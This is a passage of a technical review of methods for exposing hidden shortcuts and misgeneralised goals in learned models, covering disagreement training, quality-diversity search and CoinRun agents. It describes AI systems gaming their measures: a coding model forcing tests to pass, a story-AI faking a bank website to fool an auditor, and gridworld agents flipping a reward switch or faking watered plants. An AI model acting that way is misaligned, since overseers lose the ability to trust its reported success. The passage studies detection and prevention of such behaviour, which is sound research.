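Reweighting cannot add what the heads have not learned. In one test, an ensemble of reward-model heads matched 50.9 per cent of human comparisons about harmlessness. HyRe raised this to 57.7 per cent, but a model fine-tuned on such comparisons reached 73.3 per cent. HyRe was also ineffective on benchmarks where the inputs themselves changed greatly. Its heads were not specifically trained to disagree, so these results do not show how well HyRe would work with heads trained by DivDis or ACE.

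The system can also keep all the members, answer only when they agree, and pass the rest to a person. If one member classified animals perfectly and another classified backgrounds perfectly, then at a mix rate of 10 per cent the system would answer 90 per cent of the time without error. The person's answers would soon show which classifier to keep. But the person's workload grows with the mix rate, and members that disagree about ordinary photographs add to it for no benefit.

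### When people cannot tell which answer is right

Anyone can label a photo of a cow in the desert, but it may be much harder to tell whether an AI system's complicated plan worked. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built datasets to study this problem. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements so that they all indicate success when the real outcome is bad. For example, a coding model might force its tests to pass instead of writing working code.

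Each dataset has a trusted part, with cases simple enough for people to be sure that nobody tampered with the measurements, and an untrusted part, where the measurements may be false. The untrusted part represents cases that people do not understand, so nobody can label any of them for training. On the trusted cases, "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" always give the same answer. This is a complete spurious correlation, and people cannot resolve it by labelling disputed examples, because those are all in the untrusted part.

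Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on two of these datasets.

- In "Diamond in a Vault", each example is a short computer program. A vault starts with a diamond in it, and then code for a "robber" and a "protector" runs. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. The robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code overwrites the functions that report the shine and the description.
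- In "Generated Stories", GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit. An auditor looks at the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories the AI plans to fool the auditor, for instance with a fake copy of the website.

The researchers used CodeGen-350M for the programs and Pythia-1B for the stories, both tiny by current standards. With ACE, they trained two heads on the labelled trusted cases and the unlabelled untrusted ones. To choose between the heads without labels, they relied on the fact that tampering here only ever hides bad outcomes, so when the heads disagree, the intended one is the one that predicts "bad".

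The score is AUC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a real success above a fake one. The best existing method, probing for evidence of tampering, scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE nearly matched it on the diamonds. On the stories, ACE scored lower than probing but clearly beat the simple baselines. DivDis also beat those baselines.

Probing for evidence of tampering trains a classifier to recognise untrusted cases where the measurements contradict one another, which can be a sign of failed tampering. ACE does not use this information, so Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could be useful against a system skilled enough to leave no such contradictions. They did not test this, and no AI had learned to tamper in these datasets. The programs came from handwritten templates and the stories from prompts. ACE was also helped by a lower bound of 10 per cent,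 close to the true share of fake successes.

### Agreement as a sign of safety

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting how well models will do on new, unlabelled data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. One of the ten predicts a model's accuracy from how often it agrees with other models. The table gives the rank correlation between these predictions and the true accuracies. A value of 1 means the method ranks the models perfectly, 0 means it is no help, and a negative value means it tends to rank worse models higher.

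| Test data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with digital corruption | 0.99 |
| NICO++ (objects in different settings) | 0.93 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.47 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.16 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays), worst group | −0.53 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | −0.64 |

Agreement was one of the better methods overall, and it worked almost perfectly for digital corruption. It did much worse on the three datasets known for spurious correlations. Yu and colleagues also tested groups without a strong spurious correlation, by treating each category in a dataset of photographs and drawings separately. The correlation for agreement in these groups was between 0.68 and 0.92. They conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures.

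A shared shortcut can reverse the ranking. Suppose nine models rely on the background and one relies on the animal, and the test photographs all show cows in the desert. Each background model is always wrong but agrees with eight of the nine others, while the animal model is always right and agrees with none. This may have happened with the chest X-rays, although the benchmark does not identify the cues behind each score. Independently trained models often make the same errors, so their agreement can be high exactly where a shortcut fails.

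### Training a critic to disagree

Instead of waiting for models to disagree by chance, one can train a new model to disagree as much as possible. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use such a "critic" to estimate how badly a model could do on target data. The disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers is

their disagreement on target data − their disagreement on source data.

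A model's error is just its disagreement with the correct labels, so

target error = source error + discrepancy between the model and the correct labels.

The last term is unknown because the target data have no labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy between the model and the critic, which trains to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it on target data. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the unknown one, then

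target error ≤ source error + discrepancy between the model and the critic.

Because these quantities are estimated from samples, the full bound adds √[(s + 4t) ln(1/δ) / (2st)], where s and t are the numbers of source and target examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

This resembles D-BAT's worst-case argument, in which 40 per cent disagreement on target photographs meant an error of at most 40 per cent. With 5,000 photographs in each set and δ at 1 per cent, correcting for sampling would raise that limit by 4.8 percentage points.

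The bound holds as long as the critic disagrees enough, even if it disagrees because of fences and hasn't found the intended solution. The bound may then be too pessimistic. Disagreement training requires more of the critic, because one that relied on fences would be useless as a replacement for the model.

However, the critic is only a linear classifier on top of the original model's features or class scores, so it cannot use a cue that is missing from them. If they encode only the background, the critic's discrepancy is close to zero and the bound makes an unsafe model look safe. Rosenfeld and Garg rely on evidence that the features of deep networks usually contain enough information to avoid this.

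They tested the bound on 11 image datasets. It held in every case when the critic used the full features, and in 99 per cent of cases when it used only the class scores. Four rival methods, which are designed to give a good estimate rather than a safe bound, underestimated the error in at least 70 per cent of cases. But the bound was less precise, differing from the true error by an average of 28 points with the full features and 15 with the class scores, compared with 7 to 11 points for the rivals.

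These figures exclude models whose training makes source and target features hard to tell apart. Such training directly reduces what a critic can find, and for these models the bound based on class scores held only 75 per cent of the time.

### A better loss for the critic

Training cannot directly maximise the number of disagreements, because a small change in a network's weights usually leaves that number unchanged. It needs a smoother substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two classes, two earlier substitutes can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. One of them is the loss that Rosenfeld and Garg used,

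ln(1 + e^d),

where d is the critic's score for the model's answer minus its average score for the other classes. Marchant and colleagues replace it with

−ln(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the critic gives to the model's answer. For two classes, this is the same as D-BAT's penalty when the first network is certain.

The difference appears with three classes. Suppose the model answers "cow" and there are two possible critics.

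| Critic's probabilities for cow, camel, horse | Critic's answer | Earlier loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Cow | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 0.1, 0.899, 0.001 | Camel | 1.47 | 0.11 |

Only the second critic disagrees with the model, but the earlier loss is lower for the first. That loss penalises the second critic for giving "horse" such a low probability, which doesn't affect whether it disagrees about the cow. The new loss depends only on the probability of "cow", so it is lower for the critic that disagrees.

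Marchant and colleagues compared the new loss with Rosenfeld and Garg's on 130 combinations of model and shift. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80 per cent of them. The resulting bounds were more reliable, but with either loss they failed more often than guaranteed when δ was small. The comparison included models trained to make source and target features alike, which may partly explain the excess failures.

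They also tested the critic as an alarm for harmful changes in the data, using medical records that grade heart disease into five levels. The alarm goes off if a critic can disagree with the model much more on new patients than on patients like those in the training data. With ten new patients, the alarm distinguished changed from unchanged data with an AUC of 0.91 using the new loss and 0.82 using an earlier one. With 50 patients, both AUCs were above 0.99. The alarm needs no labels for the new patients, but it doesn't identify which cue has stopped working.

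## How novelty search and MAP-Elites build a varied collection

Disagreement training starts with models that fit the data and trains them to give different answers. Quality-diversity search grew out of a different problem, in evolutionary computation. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly copies them with random changes (mutation), favouring the candidates with the highest scores. This works if small improvements in the score lead towards the goal, but sometimes they lead to a dead end.

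### Deception and novelty search

Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze, and its score depends on how close it finishes to the exit, measured in a straight line. One corridor runs towards the exit but ends at a wall, and the only way out first leads away from the exit. A robot that drives into the corridor scores higher than one that starts along the correct route, so the algorithm keeps copying the robot in the corridor. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls this deception.

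Deception is easier to notice than a hidden shortcut. A robot stuck in a dead end scores poorly, so its designers know that something is wrong, while a model that relies on a shortcut has a perfect training score.

Lehman and Stanley's remedy, novelty search, rewards a robot for behaving differently from earlier robots and gives it no credit for getting closer to the exit. In the maze, they describe a robot's behaviour by the point where it finishes. The novelty score of a robot x is

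ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k robots whose behaviour is closest to that of x. These neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of robots that were highly novel when they first appeared. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2 and 6 has a novelty score of 3. If it finishes in a crowded dead end, with neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, its score is only 0.2. Once many robots have finished in the dead end, the algorithm therefore favours robots that go elsewhere.

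The researchers tested this in two simulated mazes, with 40 runs per method. Small neural networks steered the robots, and evolution could add neurons and connections to the networks.

| Basis for selection | Runs that solved the medium maze | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Chance | 21 | 4 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials to find a solution, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal needed 56,334. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than selecting at random.

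Novelty search worked partly because the outer walls limited where a robot could finish. When the researchers removed two of these walls, robots could score as novel by wandering in new directions outside the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2.

The results also depended on how behaviour was described. When Lehman and Stanley replaced the finishing point with the distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Two robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the exit, so a robot on the correct route could get the same description as one in a dead end. Finishing points don't distinguish between robots that reach the same place by different routes, but this did no harm in the maze, where only the destination matters.

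### MAP-Elites

Novelty search keeps unusual solutions whether or not they are any good. Quality-diversity search also wants each kind of solution to perform well. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple way to do this, called MAP-Elites. The user first chooses a performance score and a few behaviour descriptors, then divides the range of each descriptor into intervals. The combinations of intervals form the cells of a grid. After placing some random solutions in the grid, the algorithm repeats four steps:

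1. Pick a stored solution at random and make a mutated copy.
2. Test the copy to measure its performance and its descriptors.
3. Find the cell that matches the descriptors.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the solution already there. Otherwise discard it.

Suppose the solutions are designs for walking robots, performance is speed, and the descriptors are height and weight, each divided into three intervals. The search starts with a short, light robot of speed 2 and a tall, heavy one of speed 5.

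| Copy of | New robot | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, light | Short, medium weight | 3 | Stored, because the cell is empty |
| Tall, heavy | Tall, heavy | 4 | Discarded, because the occupant's speed is 5 |
| Short, medium weight | Short, light | 4 | Replaces the occupant, whose speed is 2 |
| Short, light | Medium height, medium weight | 1 | Stored, because the cell is empty |

The archive now looks like this:

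| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 3 | Empty |
| Medium height | Empty | 1 | Empty |
| Tall | Empty | Empty | 5 |

The last robot is the slowest, but it stays because it competes only with robots of similar height and weight. It may also lead to a better robot. The short, light robot of speed 4 came from a heavier one, and Mouret and Clune found that the ancestors of good solutions often lay in quite different parts of the grid. In one of their tests, small networks had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". The best network MAP-Elites found performed better than the best one from an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance.

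Coverage is the share of cells the search has filled, here 4 of 9, or 44 per cent. Mouret and Clune count only the cells that can be filled, since some combinations of height and weight may be physically impossible. The QD-score is the total performance of all stored solutions, here 4 + 3 + 1 + 5 = 13. An archive of only two robots, with speeds 6 and 7, would have the same QD-score but half the coverage.

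High coverage can hide poor performance. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) ran MAP-Elites on a maze with 1,024 cells and a maximum QD-score of 1,024,000. One run filled every cell but scored only about 421,000, because many of its robots only drove around inside a dead end.

### A robot that loses a leg

The clearest evidence that storing varied solutions can help in unforeseen conditions comes from a six-legged robot. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used MAP-Elites to collect about 13,000 ways of walking in a simulation of the undamaged robot. They measured performance as speed and used six descriptors, each the share of time that one leg touched the ground.

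The researchers then damaged the real robot without telling it what was wrong. It tried a promising gait from the archive, measured its speed, and used the result to revise its predictions for similar gaits. If a gait's speed was v in simulation and w on the damaged robot, then after that one trial, and ignoring measurement noise, the prediction for another gait is

its simulated speed + s × (w − v),

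where s is the similarity between the two gaits' descriptors, from 0 to 1. Suppose the first gait had a simulated speed of 0.30 metres per second but manages only 0.05 on the damaged robot. For a gait with a simulated speed of 0.28 and a similarity of 0.8, the prediction falls to 0.28 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.08. For one with a simulated speed of 0.25 and a similarity of 0.1, it falls only to 0.225, so the robot would probably try that kind of gait next. It stops when a measured speed reaches 90 per cent of the best remaining prediction.

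The table compares a standard hand-designed gait with the gait that the robot chose, with speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | Chosen gait (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

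The robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to adapt to a damaged leg. Results were similar when the researchers picked six descriptors at random from 63 candidates, so the designers did not have to anticipate the damage when choosing descriptors.

This is encouraging for keeping a varied population, but the robot could measure its true performance in the new conditions after every trial, which someone looking for a hidden shortcut cannot do. In the terms of disagreement training, each trial was a labelled target example. Gaits also differ in many measurable ways, which may be why random descriptors were enough to distinguish them, but two agents with different goals may move in exactly the same way throughout training.

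### Larger networks

The walking robot's gaits had only 36 adjustable numbers, whereas even a modest neural network has many thousands of weights, and a random change to all of them rarely helps. Colas, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*, therefore replaced random mutation with an estimated gradient, for networks of about 100,000 weights. From a stored network with weights θ, their method makes n = 10,000 copies, each with different random noise ε added to the weights, and measures the score F of each. The estimate is

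(1/nσ) Σ F(θ + σε) ε,

where σ sets the size of the noise. If copies in which a certain weight increased tend to score higher, the method increases that weight. The score can be performance, novelty, or each in turn.

Colas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", and disabled one joint or a whole leg after building the archive. MAP-Elites with random mutation filled far more cells than the gradient versions, but its best gait after damage scored about 1,000, which is what an ant gets for standing still. The gradient versions that optimised performance, either all the time or in turn with novelty, found gaits that kept the ant moving in every case, while the version that optimised only novelty did not. Colas and colleagues conclude that the number of cells an archive fills is a poor guide to how well it will help a robot adapt.

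Reinforcement learning provides more efficient gradients. A second network learns to estimate the future reward from each action, and its gradient shows how to change the actions to earn more. *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Pierrot, Macé and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method, PGA-MAP-Elites, that creates half of its new solutions this way and the rest by random mutation. The paper's own method uses gradients to increase diversity as well as reward. At each moment, an agent gets extra reward if its situation is far from those its nearest neighbours in the archive encounter. Someone still has to decide which features of a situation count towards that distance.

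### Deceptive rewards and the choice of descriptor

*Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity* (Feiden and Garcke, 2023) compared several methods on 100 randomly generated mazes, with six runs on each. All the methods trained a small network to steer an agent. An agent that failed to reach the exit earned more reward for finishing closer to it. MAP-Elites used random mutation here.

The first four methods in the table do not build a large archive, so they can find a solution and then lose it. Soft actor-critic is a standard reinforcement learning method. Evolution strategies use estimated gradients like those Colas and colleagues use.

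| Method | Descriptor | Returned a solution | Found one at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | None | 16.3% | 18.3% |
| Evolution strategy, reward only | None | 17.7% | 60.0% |
| Evolution strategy, novelty only | Final position | 19.7% | 64.2% |
| Evolution strategy, both | Final position | 21.9% | 63.5% |
| MAP-Elites | Final position | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| MAP-Elites | Direction of movement | 86.8% | 86.8% |
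| Voronoi-Elites | Final position | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Voronoi-Elites | Direction of movement | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Voronoi-Elites | Whole route | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Voronoi-Elites stores solutions in an archive without a grid. When the archive is full, it deletes the worse of the two solutions with the most similar behaviour. Feiden and Garcke also shrank the archive from 72 solutions to 20 at regular intervals and found that this helped the search.

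Keeping an archive explains only part of MAP-Elites' lead, because it solved more mazes than the evolution strategies even when counting every maze they had solved at any point. The QD-score did not predict success. Among the MAP-Elites versions, the one based on direction had the highest QD-score and the one based on final position had the lowest, but the two solved the same number of mazes.

In these small mazes the descriptor made little difference, but in harder ones it determined whether the search worked. Pugh and colleagues used mazes with several large dead ends and a strict time limit. One descriptor recorded the direction a robot mostly faced in each fifth of its trial. Searches that used only this descriptor did worse than a search that simply rewarded closeness to the exit, while every search that used final position did better. A robot can face in every sequence of directions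 inside the first dead end, but it must eventually leave to keep finishing in new places.

Pugh and colleagues recommend using two descriptors when the variety the user wants does not itself lead towards the goal. One of their methods rewarded novelty in both final position and direction, and its QD-score was among the best in all three mazes they used.

### The coin at the end of the level

Suppose agents are meant to fetch a coin that is always at the right end of the level, as in CoinRun. One agent goes to the coin and another just goes right, and both earn full reward on every training level.

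A designer who wants variety might choose final position as the descriptor, with three cells for left, middle and right. Both agents finish on the right, so they compete for the same cell. If they earn the same reward, MAP-Elites keeps whichever it found first. That could easily be the one that goes right, since it doesn't need to recognise a coin. The archive may also contain agents that stop in the middle or stay on the left, so it can have full coverage and look varied without any agent that seeks the coin. Its coverage and QD-score would be the same whichever agent it kept.

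A more detailed descriptor does not solve this problem. If the two agents take the same route through every training level, a descriptor that records the whole route, or whether they touched the coin, will describe them identically. They might by luck be placed in different cells because one jumps slightly earlier.

The designer also needs levels in which the goals lead to different behaviour. Suppose the designer adds two levels, one with the coin at the left-hand end and one with it on a high ledge in the middle. The agents earn no reward in these levels, and their final positions in them are the descriptors. The grid now has nine cells, and the two agents occupy different ones.

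| | Second level: left | Second level: middle | Second level: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First level: left** | | Fetch the coin | |
| **First level: middle** | | | |
| **First level: right** | | | Go right |

MAP-Elites can now keep both agents, but the other seven cells can also hold agents with full training reward. One such agent might run right in familiar levels and stand still whenever the coin is somewhere else. The cell for fetching the coin could also hold an agent that has only learned to finish on the left in one extra level and in the middle in the other. Its training reward would be just as high, so the algorithm would not favor an agent that goes to the coin wherever it is. More levels would expose such an agent, but with three positions per level, ten levels would need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells.

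Averaging the final position over levels keeps the grid small but can again put agents with the two different goals in the same cell. Suppose the coin is at the left end (position 0) in 10 of 100 levels and at the right end (position 1) in the rest. The average final position is then 0.9 for the agent that fetches the coin and 1 for the agent that goes right. If the grid has three equal cells, both agents fall in the last one.

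### Whether descriptors can be learned

In *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, Hutchinson, Herrmann and Smith (2026) still say that expert users set the descriptors in MAP-Elites. They warn that a fixed grid can waste trials on irrelevant distinctions while sampling the meaningful ones too thinly. Feiden and Garcke mention the alternative of building descriptors automatically by dimension reduction, which compresses a long record of behaviour into a few numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible.

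With learned descriptors, the designer may not have to guess which features matter, but the descriptors can only separate behaviours that differ in the record. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that fetches the coin and an agent that goes right can produce identical records, and no compression of those records can distinguish the two agents.

Levels with the coin elsewhere would supply the missing difference, but the compression might still discard it. Agents may vary in speed and jump timing in every level, while their goals affect the record only in the few levels where the coin has moved. A method that keeps the largest sources of variation could then arrange the grid by speed and leave out the agents' goals. Even with learned descriptors, the designer still has to choose suitable levels and may have to check what the descriptors measure.

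### Comparison with disagreement training

The extra levels serve the same purpose as unlabelled target data in disagreement training. In both cases, someone has to supply conditions that break the usual pairing, but they don't necessarily need to know which pairing matters.

Disagreement training then needs less guidance, because it compares the models' answers directly and nobody has to define a descriptor. But MAP-Elites, unlike DivDis and D-BAT, does not depend on a particular mix rate. It can keep two agents that differ in just one level, as long as that level has its own descriptor.

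MAP-Elites can also keep a solution that earns less than full reward, which matters for reward hacking. In the household robot example, hiding clutter earns more than tidying it. If a descriptor records how many objects end up in the right cabinet, a robot that tidies occupies a different cell from one that hides clutter, so the two do not compete. Disagreement training would tend to reject the tidying robot because it fits the reward less well. To benefit from MAP-Elites here, the designers would have to think of checking the cabinets and then choose a robot with a lower score.

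## Learned goals in agents: what diverse search and diverse reward hypotheses have shown

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents earned 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for anything else, so fetching the coin and going right earned the same reward. To test which goal the agents had learned, the researchers put the coin in random places in new levels. The agents got past the obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

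Agents trained from different random seeds made the same mistake, which supports premise 2. Repeating the training would probably have produced a population of agents that move to the right.

Similar failures occurred in mazes. A simulated mouse trained with cheese in the top right-hand corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training reward had not distinguished colour from shape, so the right choice depended on what the designers intended.

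The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor moved the agent through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall. The levels therefore contained at least two shortcuts, "go to the wall" and "keep going right". A population could include agents that learned each shortcut but none that learned to pursue the coin.

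An agent may also miss the coin because it is incompetent. To separate the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues compute the probability of an agent's route twice, averaging first over agents that pursue various goals and then over policies that pursue none. If the agent earns little reward and the first probability is higher, they count the failure as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, this test correctly classed an agent that walked to the goal's old position as pursuing a goal, and one that got stuck as not pursuing any. The test would be useful for sorting a large archive of agents, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in bigger worlds.

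### Two guesses at the reward

Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve the CoinRun problem in their 2023 paper *CoinRun*. Instead of training a varied population of agents, they generated two hypotheses about what the reward was for. Their method had four steps:

1. Train an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and record which situations earned reward.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward, and save the images from the first 50 time steps of each.
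3. Use ACE, the disagreement method described earlier, to produce two reward functions from the old and new images. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. Show a person an image that each function scores highly, ask which is right, and train the agent for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels with the chosen function as its reward.

They also tested a "prudent" agent that needed no human choice because it maximised the average of the two reward functions. The table compares these agents with the standard agent and with a simple policy that always moves right and sometimes jumps.

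| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over always going right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.5% | |
| Standard training | 59.1% | 3.6 points |
| Serves both hypotheses | 65.4% | 9.9 points |
| Serves the hypothesis a person chose | 71.7% | 16.2 points |

An agent that goes right collects many coins by accident, so the last column is more informative. The standard agent's small gain may come only from avoiding monsters and holes.

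The comparison favours the ACE agents, because they practised in the new levels and the standard agent did not. A fairer comparison would include an agent that had practised there with "go right" as its reward. But better obstacle-dodging cannot explain the whole difference, because in one level the standard agent left the coin behind and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. Even the best agent missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Without results for an agent trained on the true reward in those levels, it is hard to say how many of these misses came from a lack of skill.

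The extra training was also part of the solution. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with the correct reward throughout, and the agents still learned to move to the right. A correct reward function changes what an agent learns only in levels where pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward.

The prudent agent succeeded partly because the two goals are compatible. If each is worth 1 point, an agent that fetches the coin and then runs to the end earns an average of 1, while an agent that achieves only one goal earns 0.5. Averaging would work less well if the goals conflicted, as they do when an agent must choose between following the anti-expert and visiting the coloured spheres in the right order.

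This is the most direct evidence that varied hypotheses can correct a learned goal, but it comes from a single game with a shortcut the researchers already knew about. They were also testing their company's proprietary algorithm, and the paper does not explain how it works. Two years later, some of the same researchers published the version of ACE described earlier.

### A population of rewards

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) evolved a population of reward functions, each written as a short program and paired with an agent trained on it. One language model looked at the whole population and suggested what kind of reward to try next, and another wrote the code. The researchers scored every agent under every reward function and kept a pair only if its agent did best on its own reward and also beat an agent that acted at random.

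Each agent's scores form a profile, and the average cosine distance between profiles measures the population's diversity. Suppose the population contains a coin reward and a "go right" reward, each with its own agent. On the original CoinRun levels, both agents earn full scores under both rewards, so both profiles are (1, 1) and the distance is 0. If the coin is at the left end, the profiles become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the distance is 1. Like the measures discussed earlier, this one can detect a difference in goals only in conditions where the goals require different behavior.

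Across four simulated environments, the final populations were 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the planning model. One simulated cheetah learned to gallop backwards and another to crawl. The variety also helped with new tasks. In a card game, a controller learned to switch between 15 stored agents on ten tasks that had not been used during the evolution. After 10,000 practice games, it won 62 per cent of its games against agents trained from scratch for 20,000.

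However, the controller received a reward for each new task, and that information is missing when a shortcut is hidden. The experiment also had no intended goal for the population to recover. Its reward functions did not have to agree on a set of training levels, which competing explanations of the same reward must do.

### Searching for the conditions in which an agent fails

Quality-diversity search can also test an agent that has already been trained. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) kept the agent fixed and searched over starting conditions, such as the obstacles in front of a walking robot. Their version of MAP-Elites looks for conditions in which the agent earns as little reward as possible and sorts them by how the agent behaves, so a developer gets a collection of different failures instead of many examples of the same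 one.

They gave each method 5,000 tests and compared it with choosing conditions at random. MDPFuzz is an existing tool for testing agents.

| Change in the number of faults found | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Spacecraft landing | Up to +206% | Up to +152% | About the same |
| Taxi in a grid world | Up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

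MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing every time. Novelty search's results depended heavily on the choice of descriptors. On the walking robot, it found 90 per cent more faults than random testing with one set of descriptors and about 20 per cent fewer with another.

Finding more faults did not always mean finding more kinds of fault. In the spacecraft task, MAP-Elites found 189 per cent more kinds of faulty behaviour than random testing, judged by where and how fast the craft first touched the ground. In the other two tasks, neither quality-diversity method differed significantly from random testing on this measure. Even in the spacecraft task, the failures MAP-Elites found ended in less varied positions than those found by random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft first landed in many different places but then often hit the same edge of the landscape.

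A search like this could expose the shortcut in CoinRun if the starting conditions included the coin's position. MAP-Elites would quickly find levels where the agent earns nothing, and a person could see that the coin was away from the right-hand end in all of them. But someone has to think of moving the coin, and the test has to count missing it as a failure. The faults in this study were crashes, falls and illegal moves, so an agent that ran smoothly past the coin would not have counted as faulty.

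### Searching among agents and networks

In *Exploring Novel Quality Diversity Methods For Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Windsor, O'Shea and Wu (2023) evolved varied agents, hoping that some could handle new levels of a Zelda-like game. An agent had to find a key and then a door. The descriptor recorded whether the agent won or lost each of ten levels, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells.

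Plain MAP-Elites filled at most 10 of these cells, and its best agent won two levels, even after 570,000 evaluations. The best variant filled 277 cells, and its best agent won seven levels. That variant allowed 50,000 moves per level, although 200 are enough, so a largely random agent could sometimes win by wandering. In its runs, 99.8 per cent of the agents tested were modified copies of one that could already win a level, but the skill rarely carried over to other levels. Windsor and colleagues found little evidence of better generalisation. Their agents were mostly incompetent, so the study does not show whether a varied collection helps when competent agents have learned the wrong goal.

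In *DIVERSE*, Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026) start with a network that already works and add small layers that adjust its internal features. They then use an evolutionary algorithm to search for adjustments that preserve accuracy but change some predictions, without retraining the original weights. On handwritten digits, chest X-rays and small colour photographs, this produced several accurate networks that behaved differently. They were about as diverse as separately trained networks but took less computation to produce.

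Suppose a classifier of cows and camels has one internal feature for the animal and another for the background, but its output depends almost entirely on the background. Multiplying the background feature by zero and the animal feature by ten could turn it into an animal classifier. The search might find this adjustment, but it could also find many others that change the answers without making the network rely more on the animal. Like the methods with frozen layers, it cannot recover a cue the network has discarded. Eerlings and colleagues measured accuracy and diversity, not whether any variant avoided a known shortcut.

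### Keeping honest agents alongside cheats

*Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation* (Nilsen, 2021) describes the experiment closest to the one the defence needs. The experiment uses two games from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds in which the visible reward can differ from a hidden score for the intended behaviour. Two standard reinforcement learning agents had learned to earn the visible reward in these worlds but did poorly on the hidden score.

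In one game, an agent can push a diamond and three rocks. At each time step it earns a point if the diamond is in a goal area and loses a point for each rock there. But stepping on a switch reverses the sign for rocks, so they earn points too. An agent that plays as intended, pushing only the diamond, can earn up to 93 points in a game, while one that steps on the switch and pushes everything into the goal area can earn 300.

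An algorithm that keeps only the highest scorers would tend to discard the honest agent. Nilsen's version of MAP-Elites used the final positions of the diamond and the rocks as descriptors. The two agents leave the rocks in different places, so they can occupy different cells and both survive. This works even though the descriptors don't include whether an agent touched the switch.

In the other game, an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that appears to be watered. One square makes all the plants appear watered while the agent stands on it. Walking there and staying earns up to about 54 points, whereas agents trained on the hidden score earn around 15. The descriptors were the number of plants watered and the number of squares visited, which separate an agent that waters many plants from one that goes straight to the special square. But if two agents each water 20 plants and visit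 the same number of squares, the descriptors do not separate them, even if one spends the rest of its time on the special square. That agent earns more, so MAP-Elites would keep it and discard the other.

Nilsen ran four algorithms ten times on each game, with a million evaluations per run. The algorithms that searched for varied behaviour found and kept safe solutions better than one that mainly optimised for reward. Behaviour descriptors designed for the task made safe solutions better and more reliable, but general-purpose ones, such as counts of how often an agent moved in each direction, could also work. The opportunity to cheat sometimes hindered agents from learning the intended behaviour.

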